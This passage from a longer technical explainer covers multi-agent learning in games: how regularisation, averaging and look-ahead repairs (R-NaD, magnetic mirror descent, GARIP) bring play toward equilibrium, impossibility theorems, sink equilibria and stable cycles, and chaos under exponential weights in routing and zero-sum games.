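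The penalty also moves the equilibrium. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which both players' references put 99.9% on Heads and τ is 0.2. Play settles at p = 0.896 and q = 0.263. An opponent who knew player 1's strategy could win 0.79 per round by always choosing Tails.

The algorithm, Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), therefore repeats three steps. It adds the penalty, lets the players learn until they settle, and makes the result the new reference. In the example, the second round settles at p = 0.472, q = 0.387, and the third at p = 0.477, q = 0.501.

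The proof measures distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. Each round brings the players closer to the true equilibrium by at least the distance between the new reference and the old one, so progress can stop only when the reference stops changing. At that point each player's strategy equals its reference, so the penalty is zero and the players are at an equilibrium of the original game.

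DeepMind used R-NaD to train DeepNash, a neural network that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player has 40 pieces whose types are hidden from the opponent. In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon platform and reached third place in its all-time ranking. Each round of training ran for a fixed number of steps instead of until the network settled exactly, so the convergence proof did not strictly apply. DeepNash beat strong players, but these results don't show how close it came to equilibrium, because calculating a best response was infeasible in a game of this size.

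### Keeping the reference fixed

Magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, normally keeps the reference fixed and calls it the magnet. The update is

x′(a) ∝ [x(a) · r(a)^(τη) · exp(ηv(a))]^(1/(1 + τη))

With τ = 0, the rule is ordinary exponential weights. In a two-player zero-sum game whose largest payoff is L in absolute value, the rule converges if η is at most τ/L². Each step then divides the KL divergence from the resting point by at least 1 + τη.

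The reason for the limit is easy to see in Matching Pennies. With a uniform magnet, each step close to equilibrium multiplies the squared distance by

(1 + η²) / (1 + τη)²

The numerator is the outward drift of ordinary exponential weights, and the denominator is the pull of the magnet. At τ = η = 0.2 the ratio is 1/1.04, which equals the guaranteed factor. If a designer reduces τ to nearly zero without also reducing η, the drift exceeds the pull.

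The rule stops at a regularised equilibrium, which is where the first round of R-NaD would end. When the magnet is uniform, economists call this a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better actions but sometimes choose worse ones. To approach a true equilibrium, a designer can gradually lower τ and η or let the magnet follow the current strategy. In Sokota and colleagues' experiments on small games, both variants matched or beat counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard method for solving poker games. An improved version of CFR did better still.

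*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a later Stratego program that uses the first variant. Its training starts with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated human player, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. The computing cost of its main training run was about 1/500 of DeepNash's. Weakening the penalty too fast often made the program's play predictable and easy to exploit, while weakening it too slowly left its play underdeveloped.

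### Averaging past strategies

In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium under fictitious play and every no-regret rule, so the simplest fix is to train as usual and deploy the average strategy. This helps much less in other games, where the averages can cycle too, as they do in Shapley's game.

Averaging is easy when a strategy is a table of probabilities. A neural network stores parameters that affect the probabilities nonlinearly, so averaging the parameters generally doesn't average the probabilities. Suppose a network has a single parameter θ and plays Heads with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). It plays Heads 50% of the time at θ = 0 and 99.8% of the time at θ = 6, for an average of about 75%. But at the average parameter, θ = 3, it plays Heads 95% of the time.

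A developer could save every past network and pick one at random for each game, but this requires a lot of storage. The developer could instead train a second network to imitate past behaviour. Perolat, Munos and colleagues point out that one such method, Neural Fictitious Self-Play, kept two data sets 600 and 2,000 times the size of the game.

Averaging the parameters themselves can still help if the average favours recent networks, whose parameters are similar. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game and found that a moving average of its parameters consistently played better than the latest network. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. For Ataraxos, a similar average performed at least as well as the latest network and varied less between training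 runs. These averages may mainly smooth out noise in recent updates, so their success does not show that they recover the long-run average in the theorems.

### Using the running average as the reference

GARIP combines all three repairs. Savcı (2026), in *GARIP*, starts with an optimistic step and then moves the result a small fraction β of the way towards the player's own running average x̄:

x′ = (1 − β)x̃ + βx̄

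If play stops changing, the strategy equals its average, so the pull toward that average is zero. Any fully mixed resting point is therefore a true equilibrium, and β can stay constant.

The table gives exploitability in two small poker games, Kuhn and Leduc. Lower is better.

| Method | Kuhn | Leduc |
|---|---|---|
| GARIP | 0.076 | 0.074 |
| R-NaD | 0.301 | 0.227 |
| Magnetic mirror descent, fixed magnet | 0.538 | 0.552 |
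| Self-play without a repair | 0.373 | 0.741 |

These figures favour GARIP partly because every method used its default settings. R-NaD matched GARIP when Savcı tuned it on simpler matrix games. The poker figures measure the players' average strategies, so they do not show whether the latest strategies had stopped cycling.

GARIP's clearer advantage is that its usual settings are safer. R-NaD's reference stays fixed between resets, so if it is reset every 200 steps, it is 100 steps out of date on average and almost 200 just before each reset. A moving average with the same typical delay stays about 100 steps behind. In a simple two-player grid game, a newly trained opponent could exploit the final strategy in 10 of 40 R-NaD runs with these settings and in none of the 40 GARIP runs. Resetting R-NaD's reference every 100 steps also eliminated the failures.

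Savcı proved convergence only from starting points close to equilibrium. If β is too large, a strategy and its average can become equal too early and stop away from equilibrium. This happened above β = 0.2 in games with 6 actions and above the default of 0.02 in games with 12. The optimistic rule alone solved the same games almost exactly.

Changing the learning rule can also make an agent worse when there is no cycle to stop. In Animal Shogi, a small relative of chess, ordinary self-play improved steadily, and a newly trained opponent beat the resulting agent only 25% of the time. The same kind of opponent beat GARIP's agent 43% of the time.

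### What looking ahead achieves in other games

In 2025, *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* extended the guarantees for optimistic rules to games with non-negative weighted regret. In these games, each player can be assigned a positive weight so that the weighted sum of the players' regrets is never negative, whatever they play. Harmonic games qualify because the weighted gains from switching to the strategic centre always add up to zero, and each player's best single action does at least as well as the centre. Networks of pairwise zero-sum games also qualify, as do all two-player zero-sum games, including those whose equilibria leave some actions unused.

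Optimistic rules keep each player's regret below a constant minus a multiple of the squared changes in its strategy, after allowing for changes in the others' strategies. The weighted total of the players' regrets cannot be negative, so the squared changes have a finite sum. At least one of the first T steps is therefore no longer than about 1/√T. When a step is that short, no player can gain much by switching strategies, so the players come within ε of an equilibrium at some point in roughly the first 1/ε² steps. The full sequence converges to the set of equilibria, and to a single equilibrium if the equilibria are separated by some minimum distance.

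The theorem requires a penalty whose slope changes at a limited rate. The quadratic penalty meets this condition, but the slope of the entropic penalty becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero. The theorem therefore does not cover optimistic exponential weights, which uses the entropic penalty.

Some potential games fall outside this class. In a game where both players want to match, they can alternate between Heads–Heads and Tails–Tails. Each then earns 1 in every round, while a fixed action would have earned 0 on average. Both players have negative regret, so no positive weights can bring this game into the class. According to the same paper, it is unclear whether optimistic rules work in potential games. Looking ahead changes each update only by an amount proportional to η², which suggests it should do little harm in these games if the steps are small.

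The guarantees still cover some games that mix potential and harmonic parts. In the family that adds a matching game to Matching Pennies, every game with potentialness below 1/2 is harmonic with suitable weights, so learning rules that look ahead converge to its mixed equilibrium. Convergence slows as the matching part grows. At a = 1.9, b = 1 and η = 0.1, the extra-gradient form reduces the weighted squared distance to the equilibrium by only 1.5% per step.

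Legacci and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, for finite games in general, some learning rules keep players' total regret from growing faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Average joint play then approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria quickly, but players can still choose dominated actions. The next section explains why no such rule can guarantee a Nash equilibrium in every game.

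### Noisy payoffs and partial adoption

Looking ahead is sensitive to errors in the payoffs. In Matching Pennies, suppose each player's estimate of how much better Heads is than Tails contains an independent error with variance σ² at every step. With learning rate η, the errors in the extra-gradient form add about 2η²σ² to the squared distance from equilibrium per step, while looking ahead removes about 16η² times the squared distance. The two effects balance when the squared distance is σ²/8. Lowering the learning rate does not reduce this value, because both effects are proportional to η².

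If players observe only the opponent's latest action, noise would drive play far from equilibrium. At equilibrium, the apparent advantage of Heads is then +2 or −2 at random, so σ² is 4 and the balance point is 1/2, which is the squared distance from equilibrium to the corners of the strategy space. Averaging 100 observations per step would reduce the typical distance from equilibrium to about 0.07. Legacci and colleagues leave learning from observed payoffs in harmonic games as an open problem.

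A fixed penalty handles noise better because its pull is proportional to η rather than η². Under magnetic mirror descent with τ = 0.2 and a uniform magnet, the typical distance is about 0.16 at η = 0.02 and 0.05 at η = 0.002, even with one observation per step. The penalty also slows learning and, in most games, shifts the equilibrium.

The repairs also depend on the other players. If only player 1 looks ahead in Matching Pennies, the steps become

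p′ = p + η(4q − 2)

q′ = q + η(2 − 4p′)

because player 2 responds to player 1's tentative move. This map preserves area, and play stays on an ellipse around the equilibrium without approaching it. The 2025 theorem tolerates departures from the rule only if their total size over the whole run is finite. An agent that deviates by 1/n² in round n meets this condition, but one that deviates by 0.01 in every round does not.

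Finally, safe learning rates depend on the game's payoffs and harmonic weights, which agents learning from experience may not know. Legacci and colleagues leave open whether a version that adjusts its own learning rate can keep both the convergence and regret guarantees.

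## Where does learning go when it cannot reach an equilibrium?

When learning cannot reach an equilibrium, it often ends up circulating among a few combinations of pure actions. The direction of the players' gains is often enough to identify these combinations. Several theorems show that no learning rule of a given kind can reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. The theorems differ in their assumptions about what players know, how their strategies may change, and how much computation each step may use.

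### Rules that ignore the other players' payoffs

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's behaviour depends on its own payoffs and on what the others have done, but not on the others' payoffs. FTRL and the replicator dynamics are uncoupled. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no rule in a broad class of uncoupled rules leads to Nash equilibrium in every game.

Their 2006 theorem concerns players who see only the previous round, follow the same rule throughout and may choose at random. For more than three players, or three players with at least three actions each, no such rule is guaranteed to reach a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (Johnston, Savery and colleagues, 2026) restates this result.

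The proof relies on players being unable to see each other's payoffs. Suppose that at some combination of actions only player 1 can gain by switching. If player 1's payoffs are changed so that this combination becomes the only pure equilibrium, a rule that always succeeds must keep everyone there. The other players cannot tell the two games apart, so they must also stay put in the original game, where only player 1 can move. Hart and Mas-Colell built a game that has a pure equilibrium and also a loop of combinations, at each of which just one player can gain by switching, so play that starts on the loop never leaves it.

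They also showed that one more round of memory removes the obstacle. Each player repeats its action if the last two rounds were identical and it was making its best reply, and otherwise chooses at random. Eventually, play reaches a pure equilibrium twice in a row and stays there. This is closer to blind search than to learning. With ten players, two actions each and one pure equilibrium, it takes about a million rounds.

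### The shape of the set of equilibria

Another theorem applies even if the players know all of each other's payoffs. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some games, no deterministic rule that has no memory and changes strategies continuously has exactly the Nash equilibria as its long-run outcomes. A long-run outcome here is a combination of strategies to which play can return with arbitrarily small nudges along the way.

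One example is a three-by-three variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors whose equilibria form a closed, six-sided loop. A learning rule that drew every starting point steadily onto the loop would continuously shrink the solid strategy space into a ring, which is impossible without tearing it. Learning from some starting points must therefore stay away from the equilibria.

The same problem affects approximate equilibria in a family of similar games. With payoffs between 0 and 1, it persists even if an approximate equilibrium is allowed to leave each player able to gain up to about 0.09 by switching strategies. This family has positive measure, so a randomly drawn game has a non-zero chance of belonging to it.

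The theorem for exact equilibria is narrow. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that it relies on a degenerate game, one with numerical coincidences that a tiny change in payoffs would remove. The theorem also requires play to approach a whole connected set of equilibria uniformly. Without these conditions, a trivial rule works, which is to pick one equilibrium and move everyone straight towards it. This rule converges in every game from every starting point, but someone has to find the equilibrium first.

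### The cost of each step

Finding a Nash equilibrium is computationally hard, even with two players. The problem is complete for a class of search problems called PPAD, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in the class. A method runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No one knows of such a method for finding equilibria, and most researchers believe that none exists, which is to say that P does not equal PPAD.

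A learning rule with cheap steps that always reached equilibrium in a polynomial number of steps would be such a method. This leaves open whether a rule with cheap steps could get there very slowly. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that it could not: if a rule with polynomial-time steps converges to equilibrium in every game, then P equals PPAD. They proved three more limited results:

- If the rule that heads straight for one equilibrium had cheap steps, P would equal PPAD. A single step gives a line that contains an equilibrium, and they found a polynomial-time method for locating equilibria on a given line.
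- A more elaborate rule divides the strategy space into regions and steers play towards a different equilibrium in each. If its steps were cheap, randomised algorithms could quickly solve a large class of problems that most researchers consider intractable (NP would equal RP).
- Suppose a rule with cheap steps came with a cheap measure of progress that improved at every step until equilibrium. Finding equilibria would then reduce to a form of local search, and PPAD would equal a smaller class called CLS. Most researchers believe that the two classes differ.

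In a potential game, the potential is such a measure of progress. This is consistent with the third result, which concerns rules that work in all games.

The general conjecture is unproved, and Biggar and colleagues explain why it may be hard to settle. The usual kind of proof would query the learning rule at a polynomial number of points and use the results to find an equilibrium. But a convergent rule can take tiny, uninformative steps at those points and move toward an equilibrium everywhere else.

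### The preference graph

If no practical rule reaches equilibrium in every game, we can still ask where learning goes. The preference graph partly answers this. It has the same nodes and edges as the graph of gains used in the potential–harmonic split, but replaces each label with an arrow pointing in the direction that increases the payoff of the player who moves.

A sink equilibrium is a group of action combinations in which you can get from any combination to any other by following arrows, and no arrow leads out of the group. A strict Nash equilibrium is a sink equilibrium with a single member. Every finite game has at least one sink equilibrium, because following the arrows at random must eventually lead into a group with no way out. *Preference graphs* (Biggar and Shames, 2025) explains that a computer can find all of them in time proportional to the size of the graph. However, the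 graph grows exponentially with the number of players.

Shapley's variant of Rock-Paper-Scissors, from 1964, shows how a sink equilibrium can differ from a Nash equilibrium. In the version used here, the winner earns 2, the loser 1, and each player 0 in a tie. After a tie, either player gains by switching to any other action, so arrows lead out of the three ties and none lead in. In the other six combinations, the winner cannot improve, and the loser gains 1 by switching to the action that beats the winner's. With player 1's action first, the arrows form a loop:

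Paper–Rock → Paper–Scissors → Rock–Scissors → Rock–Paper → Scissors–Paper → Scissors–Rock → Paper–Rock

This loop is the game's only sink equilibrium. It contains no ties, but players tie a third of the time in the game's only Nash equilibrium, where both play uniformly at random.

James Jordan's 1993 game has three players with two actions each. In one version, each player earns 1 by differing from the next player in a circle and 0 otherwise. If all three choose the same action, everyone wants to switch. In the other six combinations, exactly one player matches the next and wants to switch. The arrows again form a six-step loop, with H for Heads and T for Tails:

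HHT → THT → THH → TTH → HTH → HTT → HHT

In the only Nash equilibrium, every player chooses each action with equal probability. As in Shapley's game, fictitious play and the replicator dynamics generally move away from the equilibrium and towards the loop.

Leaving the equilibrium can make the players better off. In this version of Shapley's game, the players together earn 3 at every step of the loop, compared with 2 at the equilibrium. In Jordan's game, they earn 2 instead of 1.5. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues showed in 2011 that the difference in Jordan's game can be arbitrarily large. Suppose that choosing Tails when the next player chooses Heads earns M instead of 1. The players' total is then M + 1 at every step of the loop and 3M/(M + 1) at the equilibrium, which is always below 3. At M = 10, the totals are 11 and 2.7. At each step, however, one of the three players earns nothing.

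### When sink equilibria determine the attractors

Biggar and Shames report a proof that every attractor of the replicator dynamics contains at least one sink equilibrium, so a game has only finitely many attractors. The examples above suggest that a game's sink equilibria might be enough to identify all its attractors, and Biggar and Shames, among others, conjectured that the two correspond one to one. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025) disproved the conjecture in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*.

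One counterexample relies on a small part of a three-player game. In this part, each player chooses 0 or 1, and everyone earns 1 if an odd number of players choose 1, and nothing otherwise. From 000, any player gains by switching to 1. After one player has switched, nobody gains by moving again within this part of the game, so no path of arrows leads from 000 to 111.

The replicator dynamics can still connect them because the players change their strategies simultaneously. If all three start with the same probability w of choosing 1, their probabilities remain equal and follow

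dw/dt = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)²

The right side is never negative, so if play starts near 000, w rises to 1/2. From there, any upward perturbation, however small, moves play to 111. In the full game, 000 and 111 belong to different sink equilibria, but any attractor that contains 000 must also contain 111. The game therefore has fewer attractors than sink equilibria. A more complicated construction produces the same result with two players.

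For two-player games, Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a condition under which a sink equilibrium does determine an attractor, which consists of the sink equilibrium and all mixtures that use only its action combinations. The condition concerns every two-by-two part of the game that has exactly three of its four corners in the sink equilibrium. At the corner diagonally opposite the missing one, the sum of the players' gains from switching to their other actions must never be positive. In Shapley's game, one player would gain 1 and the other would lose 1 at each such corner, so the loop meets the condition. All two-player zero-sum and potential games meet it too.

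Other FTRL rules face similar constraints. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) proves that a subgame, which restricts each player to some of their actions, attracts nearby play exactly when no player can leave it without lowering their own payoff. More general groups of action combinations may fail to attract nearby play even when no arrows lead out of them. The paper constructs a three-player game in which play drifts away from such a group, and it provides a stronger test that uses the sizes of the payoffs.

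### How play moves around a stable cycle

We can describe more completely where learning goes when it cycles. This description is easiest to derive under the best-response dynamics, a continuous form of fictitious play in which each player always uses the action with the highest accumulated score.

In Jordan's game with payoffs of 1, suppose player 1 has just switched from Heads to Tails. Player 2 keeps playing Heads for the next two steps of the loop, so player 1's score for Tails pulls ahead of its score for Heads by 1 per unit of time. Player 2 then switches to Tails, and the lead shrinks at the same rate. Player 1 switches back when the lead reaches zero. If Tₖ is the time spent at step k, then

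T₄ = T₂ + T₃

The same holds for every later step, so each stay lasts as long as the previous two combined, as in the Fibonacci sequence. Soon each stay is about 1.62 times as long as the one before it.

A developer could easily mistake one of these long stays for convergence. After a stay of 1,000 updates, the next lasts about 1,620 and the one after that about 2,620. The time average does not settle either, because each stay, when it ends, accounts for about 38% of the training time so far.

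Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, turned this kind of calculation into a general test. Between switches, every score changes at a constant rate, so one lap around a given sequence of action combinations multiplies the vector of scores by a fixed matrix. The sequence is stable if two conditions hold:

1. The matrix has a real eigenvalue above 1 that is larger in absolute value than all the others.
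2. Scores in proportion to the corresponding eigenvector make the players follow the sequence, with a positive stay at every step.

In Jordan's game, this eigenvalue is about 18, so the stays become about 18 times longer over six steps. In Matching Pennies it is 1, so each lap takes as long as the last and the loop neither attracts nor repels nearby play.

The test checks a given sequence in polynomial time, but it does not find the sequence. It is an open question whether a computer can efficiently find a stable cycle or determine that a game has none.

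The 2026 paper also proves that a sequence is stable under the best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamics. The two dynamics differ mainly around each switch, when a player's two best actions have similar scores and the replicator dynamics mix them. This transition takes a roughly fixed amount of time, so it becomes a negligible part of the lap as the stays get longer.

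Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a cycle that is also a sink equilibrium is always an attractor of the replicator dynamics, for any number of players and any sizes of gains. So in Jordan's game, the direction of the arrows is enough to show that the loop attracts play, whatever the value of M. Earlier proofs for this game covered only special payoffs. For a cycle of length four, though, the attractor is the whole two-by-two subgame that the cycle spans, and play inside the subgame follows closed loops, as in Matching Pennies.

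### Direction and size of gains

The preference graph uses only the direction of each gain, whereas the potential–harmonic split also uses its size. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that direction is enough to determine the attractor in two-player zero-sum games, so two games with the same preferences have the same attractor even if their payoffs differ. The prediction is therefore robust to errors in the payoffs, but it can be imprecise. In Matching Pennies, for example, the attractor is the entire strategy space.

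A variation on Shapley's game shows what the graph can miss. Keep the payoffs of 2 for winning and 1 for losing, but let each player earn c in a tie. At c = 1.5, the payoffs always add up to 3, and the game is ordinary Rock-Paper-Scissors, which is purely harmonic. The reasoning used for Jordan's game gives the length of each stay on the six-step loop:

T₄ = (2 − c)T₃ + (1 − c)T₂ + T₁

| Tie payoff c | Sink equilibrium | Harmonic share | Does the loop attract play? |
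|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The six-step loop | 25% | Yes; stays grow by a factor of 2.55 |
| 1.4 | All nine combinations | 98.7% | Yes, from many starting points; stays grow by a factor of 1.08 |
| 1.5 | All nine combinations | 100% | No; play is recurrent |
| 1.6 | All nine combinations | 98.7% | No |

The last three games have identical preference graphs but behave differently. The games with c = 1.4 and c = 1.6 even have the same harmonic share, but their potential parts differ. At c = 1.4 the potential part discourages ties and so pushes play towards the loop, while at c = 1.6 it rewards ties. The full split contains this information because its two parts add up to all the gains in the game, but the harmonic share and potentialness leave it out.

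At c = 1.4, the loop is stable but is not an attractor in the strict sense. An attractor must draw in all nearby starting points, but a loser who mixes only between the losing action and the tying one will drift towards the tie and away from the loop. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that most stable cycles are not attractors for this reason, so a list of attractors can leave out cycles that learning agents are likely to follow.

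### Large random games

The impossibility theorems require only one game in which a rule fails, so they do not show that failure is common. Johnston and colleagues studied how often a simple rule succeeds in games with random preferences and no ties. In each round, each player repeats its last action with some fixed probability and otherwise makes its best reply to the previous round. The 2006 theorem covers this rule, so the rule must fail in some games.

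Players who choose best replies but sometimes repeat their last action provably reach a pure equilibrium in almost all random games that have one, provided there are enough players relative to the number of actions. The fraction of exceptions shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. In nearly all of these games, a path of best replies leads to every pure equilibrium from every combination of actions that isn't one. Players can follow such a path because, when the others repeat their last actions, occasionally only one player moves at a time.

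Paths are plentiful because each additional player adds another possible way out of a combination. A trap like Hart and Mas-Colell's needs a loop of combinations that each leave only one player dissatisfied. If each player has two actions, the probability that a given combination does this is about 1% with ten players and about 0.002% with 20.

Such paths can exist even when a game has a large harmonic part, as random games with many players typically do. Exponential weights still often fails in these games because it follows a single course from each starting point, while the random rule keeps trying different paths until one reaches an equilibrium.

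The theorem does not limit how long that search takes, and Johnston and colleagues expect the time to grow exponentially. The theorem also does not cover the roughly 37% of large random games that have no pure equilibrium. If the number of players stays fixed while the number of actions grows, the fraction of games in which every pure equilibrium is reachable from everywhere no longer approaches one.

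Random draws also miss some important games almost entirely. For example, potential games, a standard model of traffic congestion, almost never arise when preferences are random and there are many players.

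## When does learning become chaotic, and what can still be predicted?

Learning can become chaotic when agents overreact to recent results, even in a potential game, or when their interests conflict. Chaos makes individual moves impossible to forecast far ahead, but long-run averages can remain predictable.

### Two definitions of chaos

One definition of chaos is the exponential growth of small initial differences. The Lyapunov exponent is the average rate of this growth, and a positive exponent indicates chaos. For a rule that updates a single number, the exponent is the average logarithm of the absolute slope of the update along the trajectory. Researchers usually estimate it from simulations. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) proposes similar measurements of stability and sensitivity from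 the training runs of neural networks, where exact analysis is impossible.

The other definition comes from a 1975 paper by Tien-Yien Li and James Yorke. A system is Li–Yorke chaotic if it has an uncountable set of starting points from which any two trajectories repeatedly come arbitrarily close but also keep separating. For a continuous update of a single number within an interval, one cycle of length three implies both Li–Yorke chaos and cycles of every other length.

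A cycle of length three is easier to certify than a Lyapunov exponent. *Ergodic Deviation-Robust Equilibrium under Mirror Descent Learning in Finite Games* (2026) uses a computer-checked calculation to locate such a cycle within 10⁻¹³. The paper relies on this cycle because learning rates that produce chaos are interleaved with rates that produce periodic play, so an exponent measured at one rate may not hold at a nearby one.

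### A potential game that becomes chaotic

Suppose a large population of drivers chooses between two roads every day, and the cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied this game under exponential weights. Let x be the share of drivers on road 1, N the total traffic and b the share at which both roads cost the same. With suitable units, road 1 costs N(x − b) more than road 2. If η is the learning rate, the next day's share is

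x′ = x / [x + (1 − x) · exp(a(x − b))]

where a = ηN. The game has a potential with a single minimum at x = b (drivers lower it, because it measures cost), so with small enough steps the drivers settle there.

Close to b, each update multiplies the deviation from equilibrium by 1 − ab(1 − b). If a is large, this number is below −1. Too many drivers then leave the crowded road at once, and the other road becomes even more crowded. The equilibrium is therefore unstable when

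a > 2 / [b(1 − b)]

For b = 0.4, the limit is 8.33, so at a learning rate of 0.01, learning becomes unstable when traffic exceeds 833 units. Halving the learning rate only doubles this threshold.

The table gives the long-run behaviour for several values of a and b.

| a | b | Share of drivers on road 1 in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | Settles at 40% |
| 10 | 0.4 | Alternates between 11% and 69% |
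| 14 | 0.4 | Repeats 85%, 1%, 71%, 3% |
| 31.047 | 0.374875 | Irregular |
| 40 | 0.4 | Repeats 96%, 0%, 4%, 100%, 0% |

At b = 0.4, the two-day cycle becomes a four-day cycle at a ≈ 13.7. As a increases further, the cycle length keeps doubling, and then the dynamics become chaotic. The values in the irregular row come from *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2026).

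Chotibut and colleagues proved that for any b other than 1/2, the system is Li–Yorke chaotic once a is large enough. An example with a = 40, b = 0.4 and 25% of drivers starting on road 1 shows how the proof works. The share on road 1 rises to 99% on the first day, falls to almost zero on the second and reaches 6% on the third. For a continuous update, a rise on the first day and a value below the starting one after three days guarantee a cycle of length three.

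Yet at a = 40, the last row of the table, almost every starting point leads to a stable five-day cycle. Small differences between runs shrink by about 82% every five days, so the Lyapunov exponent is negative. Bielawski and colleagues report that whenever b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms, a cycle of length n attracts almost every starting point for large enough a. Li–Yorke chaos therefore does not guarantee that an observer would see irregular behaviour, because the chaotic trajectories may be vanishingly rare.

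When the roads are identical (b = 1/2), chaos never appears. Above a = 8, almost every starting point leads to a two-day cycle. At a = 20, 99.3% of drivers take one road one day and the other the next.

### What the split leaves out

The potential–harmonic split describes the game but not the size of the learning steps. The theorem behind the split covers finite games, so it applies directly to a version with just two drivers. This version is a potential game, so its harmonic share is zero at every learning rate. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2018), in *Family of chaotic maps from game theory*, showed that two drivers who start with the same probabilities follow the same equation as the large population, so a high learning rate can make them chaotic too.

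Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the harmonic share and potentialness unchanged, but under exponential weights it has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by ten. Predicting whether agents will settle therefore requires knowing the product of the learning rate and the payoffs as well as the proportions of the potential and harmonic parts.

The two-driver game also shows that overreaction depends on agents moving together. If the drivers start with different probabilities, they can settle on separate roads, and either assignment of drivers to roads is stable. The large population cannot avoid overreaction this way, because all its members respond to the same costs in the same way.

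Reducing the learning rate over time may not end the chaos if traffic keeps growing. For example, if the learning rate on day n is proportional to 1/√n and traffic is proportional to √n, a stays constant and the chaos continues.

### Chaos from conflict

Conflict can cause chaos even in continuous time, where there are no steps to overshoot. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer studied the replicator dynamics in a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors where a tie gives one player a bonus and the other an equal penalty, so the game stays zero-sum. Without the bonus, the trajectories are regular. With it, some starting points lead to chaos and others do not.

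The bonus leaves the equilibrium at equal probabilities, so both versions have a harmonic share of 100% and are therefore recurrent, whether or not chaos occurs.

Chaos needs more dimensions than Matching Pennies has. When two players have two actions each, two numbers describe their strategies, and the product that stays constant in a harmonic game confines play to a loop. With three actions each, four numbers describe their strategies, and the constant product confines play only to a three-dimensional surface.

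Limits on which players affect one another can rule out chaos in much larger games. In *Non-chaotic limit sets in multi-agent learning*, Czechowski and Piliouras (2023) studied connected games, such as Jordan's game, in which each player has two actions and a payoff affected by at most one other player. They proved that a broad class of FTRL rules in continuous time has no chaotic attractors in these games, whatever the payoffs and the number of players. They also give examples in which extra connections produce chaos.

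### Expanding and shrinking volumes

Discrete steps add another source of sensitivity. Cheung and Piliouras proved their chaos result for exponential weights by following a small region of possible scores, whose volume would stay constant in continuous time. In Matching Pennies, let P and Q be the players' score leads of Heads over Tails. One step gives

P′ = P + η(4q − 2)

Q′ = Q + η(2 − 4p)

Here p and q are the probabilities of Heads, which depend on P and Q respectively. The determinant of this map's derivatives gives the factor by which a small area grows:

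1 + 16η²p(1 − p)q(1 − q)

At η = 0.1, the area grows by 1% per step near the equilibrium. A region whose area grows exponentially must also get wider, so some trajectories that start close together separate exponentially fast as long as play stays away from the boundary.

This kind of sensitivity doesn't always look irregular. Near the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, trajectories spiral outwards in an orderly way while the area expands. A large difference in scores may also have little effect on behaviour, since a player almost always chooses Heads whether Heads leads by 10 points or 20.

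If both players want to match, as in a coordination game, the plus sign in the growth factor becomes a minus and the area shrinks. Cheung and Piliouras proved in 2020 that optimistic exponential weights, which looks ahead, reverses both signs, so volume shrinks in zero-sum games and expands in coordination games. Play can still converge when volume expands, because the players' probabilities can settle on a match while their scores keep moving apart.

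Cheung and Tao (2020) extended this analysis to mixed games in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*. They use the older split into common interest and conflict because the two parts' effects on volume add up. In the family of games that combines a matching game with Matching Pennies, these effects cancel exactly at a potentialness of 1/2, which is also where strict equilibria appear.

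In one of Cheung and Tao's examples, the conflict part is Rock-Paper-Scissors with a stake of 8. The common-interest part combines payoffs that don't affect volume with one quarter of the Rock-Paper-Scissors payoffs, which both players receive with the same sign. The effect on volume depends on the square of the payoffs, so the common-interest part offsets 1/16 of the expansion. Volume still expands, at 15/16 of the rate the conflict part alone would produce.

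### Random games with more players

In their simulations of random games, Sanders and colleagues used experience-weighted attraction, a variant of exponential weights with which economists model how people learn. Each action has a score Q, which changes from round to round as follows:

Q′ = (1 − α)Q + current payoff

A player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's score and β measures how strongly the player favours high scores. Each round, the player forgets a fraction α of the old score, called the memory loss. When α = 0, this is exponential weights with learning rate β.

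Sanders and colleagues drew payoffs from normal distributions and varied the correlation between players' payoffs from zero-sum to identical. Payoff tables grow quickly with the number of players, so the simulations ranged from two players with 50 actions each to five players with four each. For each setting, the team ran up to 500,000 steps from 500 random starting points.

When memory loss was low, learning was usually chaotic in competitive games, while cooperative games mostly had many stable points. In the most complex chaos, the probability of a single action could vary by a factor of 10²⁰.

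For larger games, they calculated when a single stable outcome exists as the number of actions approaches infinity. If the players' payoffs are uncorrelated, the condition is

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

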